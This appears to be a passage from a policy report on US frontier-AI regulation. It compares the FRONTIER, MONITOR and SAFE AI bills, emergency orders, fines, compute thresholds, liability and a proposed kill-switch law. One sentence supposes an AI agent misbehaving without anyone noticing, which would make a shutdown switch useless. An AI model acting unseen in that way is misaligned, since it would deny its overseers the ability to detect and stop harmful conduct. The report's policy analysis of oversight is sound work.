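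The United States has divided the work among several departments. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a June order told CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, to direct other agencies to protect their systems, possibly using frontier models. The Treasury will help lead work on a secret benchmark that determines which models the government's voluntary reviews cover. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, little is public about which Treasury office will do this or how capable it is. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would add a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy.

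Some of this division makes sense. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct, which few people at NIST could do. But the departments would compete for the same small group of people who know how frontier models work. If each hired five of them, none would have enough to run a serious evaluation.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, gives some idea of what an agency with deep expertise can do. In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into weaknesses in cryptography, after the companies told the government what their models had found. The NSA wanted any further work kept to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and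 Ford, 2026) reports that the NSA also called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

The NSA employs many cryptographers, so it could judge the mathematics itself and ask for something specific. Services Australia, by contrast, took 12 days just to ask OpenAI for details of the Medicare breach. But the NSA's request was not binding. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause.

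The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it collects intelligence by breaking codes and may want to keep some weaknesses secret for its own use. The public can't tell whether that affected its request. The same conflict caused trouble after 2006, when NIST approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon suspected that the method contained a hidden way in, and NIST withdrew it after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013. NIST's outside advisers concluded in 2014 that it needed more cryptographers of its own, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary.

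That advice applies quite well to AI. A civilian body is probably the best place for most testers to work because it can publish, recruit foreign researchers more easily and work with universities. It could borrow specialists from a security agency for tests that involve weapons or secret systems, but the civilian body's own staff would need to understand the results.

### What the public can see

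Some secrecy is necessary. A full description of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, at least until the developer fixed the weakness. Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents developers from training their models to do well on it, but then outsiders can't check whether it measures anything important or whether officials applied it fairly.

American regulators crash-test new cars and publish the results, which ABC News contrasts with how AI is tested. An AI testing body could publish more than CAISSI does now without helping attackers. It could promptly name the model, the access its testers had and the risks they examined, and say whether they found anything serious. It could publish the technical details after the flaws are fixed or on a set date. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISSI found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, so the delay need not always be long.

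Publication matters more as governments start to control access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. A hospital or software company that the government excluded would find it hard to challenge a decision the government had not officially made.

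### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations, the kind of private assessor that Fathom has promoted. The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead have government evaluators test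 models inside the companies. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

| | Who tests models | What officials would need to judge | Funding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Private verifiers | Whether a verifier is competent, and when a danger justifies an emergency order | None authorised in the July text | Three sets of rules within 180 days in the July text |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers | Whether each model is safe enough to release | No figure in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | No date in the same comparison |
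| SAFE AI | Government evaluators | Whether a model meets safety standards, and how fast capabilities may grow | No figure in the sponsors' announcement | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

MONITOR would need fewer government testers than SAFE AI, but its officials might need just as much judgement. They would have to approve or reject each release, and a verifier's report may be 200 pages long and still leave the hardest question open. They would also feel commercial pressure to approve models quickly. Under SAFE AI, officials would do the technical work themselves, so they would know more when deciding, but the government would first have to hire many more specialists.

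The history of FRONTIER suggests that powers are easier to write into a bill than money. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, as it then was, and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) compared that with a current budget of $15 million, a higher figure than the Associated Press later reported. At the earlier assumption of $300,000 per specialist, $100 million would pay for about 333 people, more than double the 160 testers in the higher earlier estimate for five areas of risk. An authorisation does not guarantee the money, though, because Congress has to appropriate it separately.

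The July text of the FRONTIER Act dropped the money and the hiring power. It also no longer mentioned CAISI and gave the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the definitions created this post, which had very limited power to charge fees. The new official would have had to find staff, license the verifiers and write the main rules within 180 days. Japan's new nuclear regulator took years to fix its inspections, even though it inherited a whole body of engineers.

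The July text also shows how much expertise an emergency power requires. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It restricts the model's development, release or internal use and expires after 45 days.
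3. A final order requires a written finding that the risk exists. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

These protections are reasonable, since a mistaken order could cost a company billions of dollars. But the secretary would have about six weeks to turn a preliminary determination into a finding that could survive questioning by the developer's experts. Without testers in the department, he would depend on the verifier, which the developer had hired. The bank supervisors' experience suggests that officials who expect a difficult hearing may wait for more evidence and act too late.

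Fines may also be too small to deter a large developer. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and breaking most other rules up to $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it might decide that paying the smaller fine for a month was cheaper than delaying a product. Willful violation of an emergency order would be a crime, which is harder to treat as a cost of business.

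SAFE AI's main weakness is its timetable, as Hashim and colleagues argue. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

in the 18 months before most of the measures applied. Even at AISI's older estimate of eight months, it would grow nearly fivefold. The commerce secretary would have emergency powers for most of that time without the embedded evaluators who could best tell him when to use them. Congress could reduce this gap by funding the hiring at once and letting the first evaluators start work before all the standards were ready.

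The sponsors may still change this. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer asks experts and safety leaders for comments on the text. Meanwhile, the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This will bring results sooner than any of the bills could, but it does not settle who in government will read the audits.

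### The case for simple rules

If governments are bad at building expertise, they could choose rules that need less of it. Calabria, then at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, makes this case for regulation in general in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2016). He argues that special interests have the most influence when an issue is so complex that officials need the industry to explain it. McCarty's model has the same implication. Complex rules also make it harder for the public to see whether the system works. Calabria's example is bank capital, the money a bank can lose before it can't pay its creditors. He writes that as the standards for measuring capital became more complicated, banks seemed to hold less of it.

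Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for this view. A plain requirement to hold more capital would have applied whether or not examiners felt confident enough to act. But the bank also stayed within simple rules that already existed. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above those levels until it failed, because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. It was also too small to qualify for the strictest supervision. In both cases, a person who understood the bank could see a danger that the numbers in the rules did not show.

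The best simple rules for AI depend on facts that take little skill to establish. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version of FRONTIER would have required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia. An official can identify a late report by comparing dates, but finding an unreported incident is much harder.

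The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would create another fairly simple duty. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. An inspector could test this by ordering a drill and timing it. However, a switch is of little use if nobody notices that an agent is misbehaving, and it would not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

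*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics for the state's governor, records doubts about regulators' capacity. These doubts are a good reason not to ask an agency to make dozens of difficult judgements in its first year, but a weaker reason to leave it without experts, because somebody has to notice when a simple rule stops working.

### What each kind of rule misses

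Fixed thresholds go out of date most visibly. The July FRONTIER text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose each year better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ next year and 0.75 × 10²⁶ the year after. By then, an equally dangerous model would fall outside the law. The text would have let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

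The same text reserved its heavier duties for companies with both large revenues and large spending. A developer had to hire a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded company that sold almost nothing and used its models mainly to build better ones could therefore have avoided that duty, even though it might be the company officials most needed to examine.

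Thresholds for harm have a similar problem. FRONTIER counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach was far below this threshold. Developers would still have had to report many smaller incidents, including some that caused no harm, but the government's emergency power would not have covered them. This avoids shutting down a model over a minor break-in, but officials might see a series of small incidents and have to wait for evidence of a large one before using that power.

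Liability leaves more of the judgement to courts. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, the court needs to establish only that the model caused the harm and how much the harm cost. Developers, who know most about their models, would then have a reason to look for cheap ways to prevent harm without officials having to tell them how.

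But a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm to the public is $5 billion, while the developer's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. If removing the risk costs $1 billion, the public would want the developer to spend it, but the developer would lose money. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, though the insurer would need to judge the risk. Victims also have to know who harmed them, and Australia might never have learned about the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

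Structural limits restrict what companies can build or how fast, much as breaking up a large bank limits the damage it can do. SAFE AI would let the regulator require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The regulator could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

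Limits on inputs need much less skill to enforce than limits on capabilities. Officials can count processors and check electricity bills, though they may miss a company that gets more from the same machines. Measurements of capability can vary widely with the method used. METR's methods produced estimates that Anthropic's models were improving between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. If the law capped the speed-up at two times, the company could comply by one method and break the law by another, so officials would have to understand both.

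In theory, broad principles adapt best to new technology, but they can be hard to apply. FRONTIER's verifiers would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. That test would still make sense for a kind of model nobody has thought of, but two honest experts could disagree about the same model, and an official without expertise would have trouble choosing between them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related objection, that the most important requirements in a blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet.

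| Approach | Skill that officials or courts need | What it can miss when technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for computing or revenue | Little, until somebody has to revise it | Smaller models that become equally capable, and developers with few sales |
| Liability | Enough to trace harm to a model and value it | Harm that is too large to pay for or that nobody traces |
| Limit on inputs | Some, to measure computing | Better results from the same computing |
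| Limit on capability growth | A lot, to measure ability reliably | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| Broad safety principle | A lot, for every important decision | Any risk that officials don't understand |

A government with few specialists could start with reporting deadlines, shutdown drills and limits on inputs, and have its specialists concentrate on a few difficult cases. It would also need to let them raise or lower the thresholds. Otherwise, if a tester found that a model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations could attack a power grid, they would have to wait for Congress to amend the law before the threshold could be lowered.
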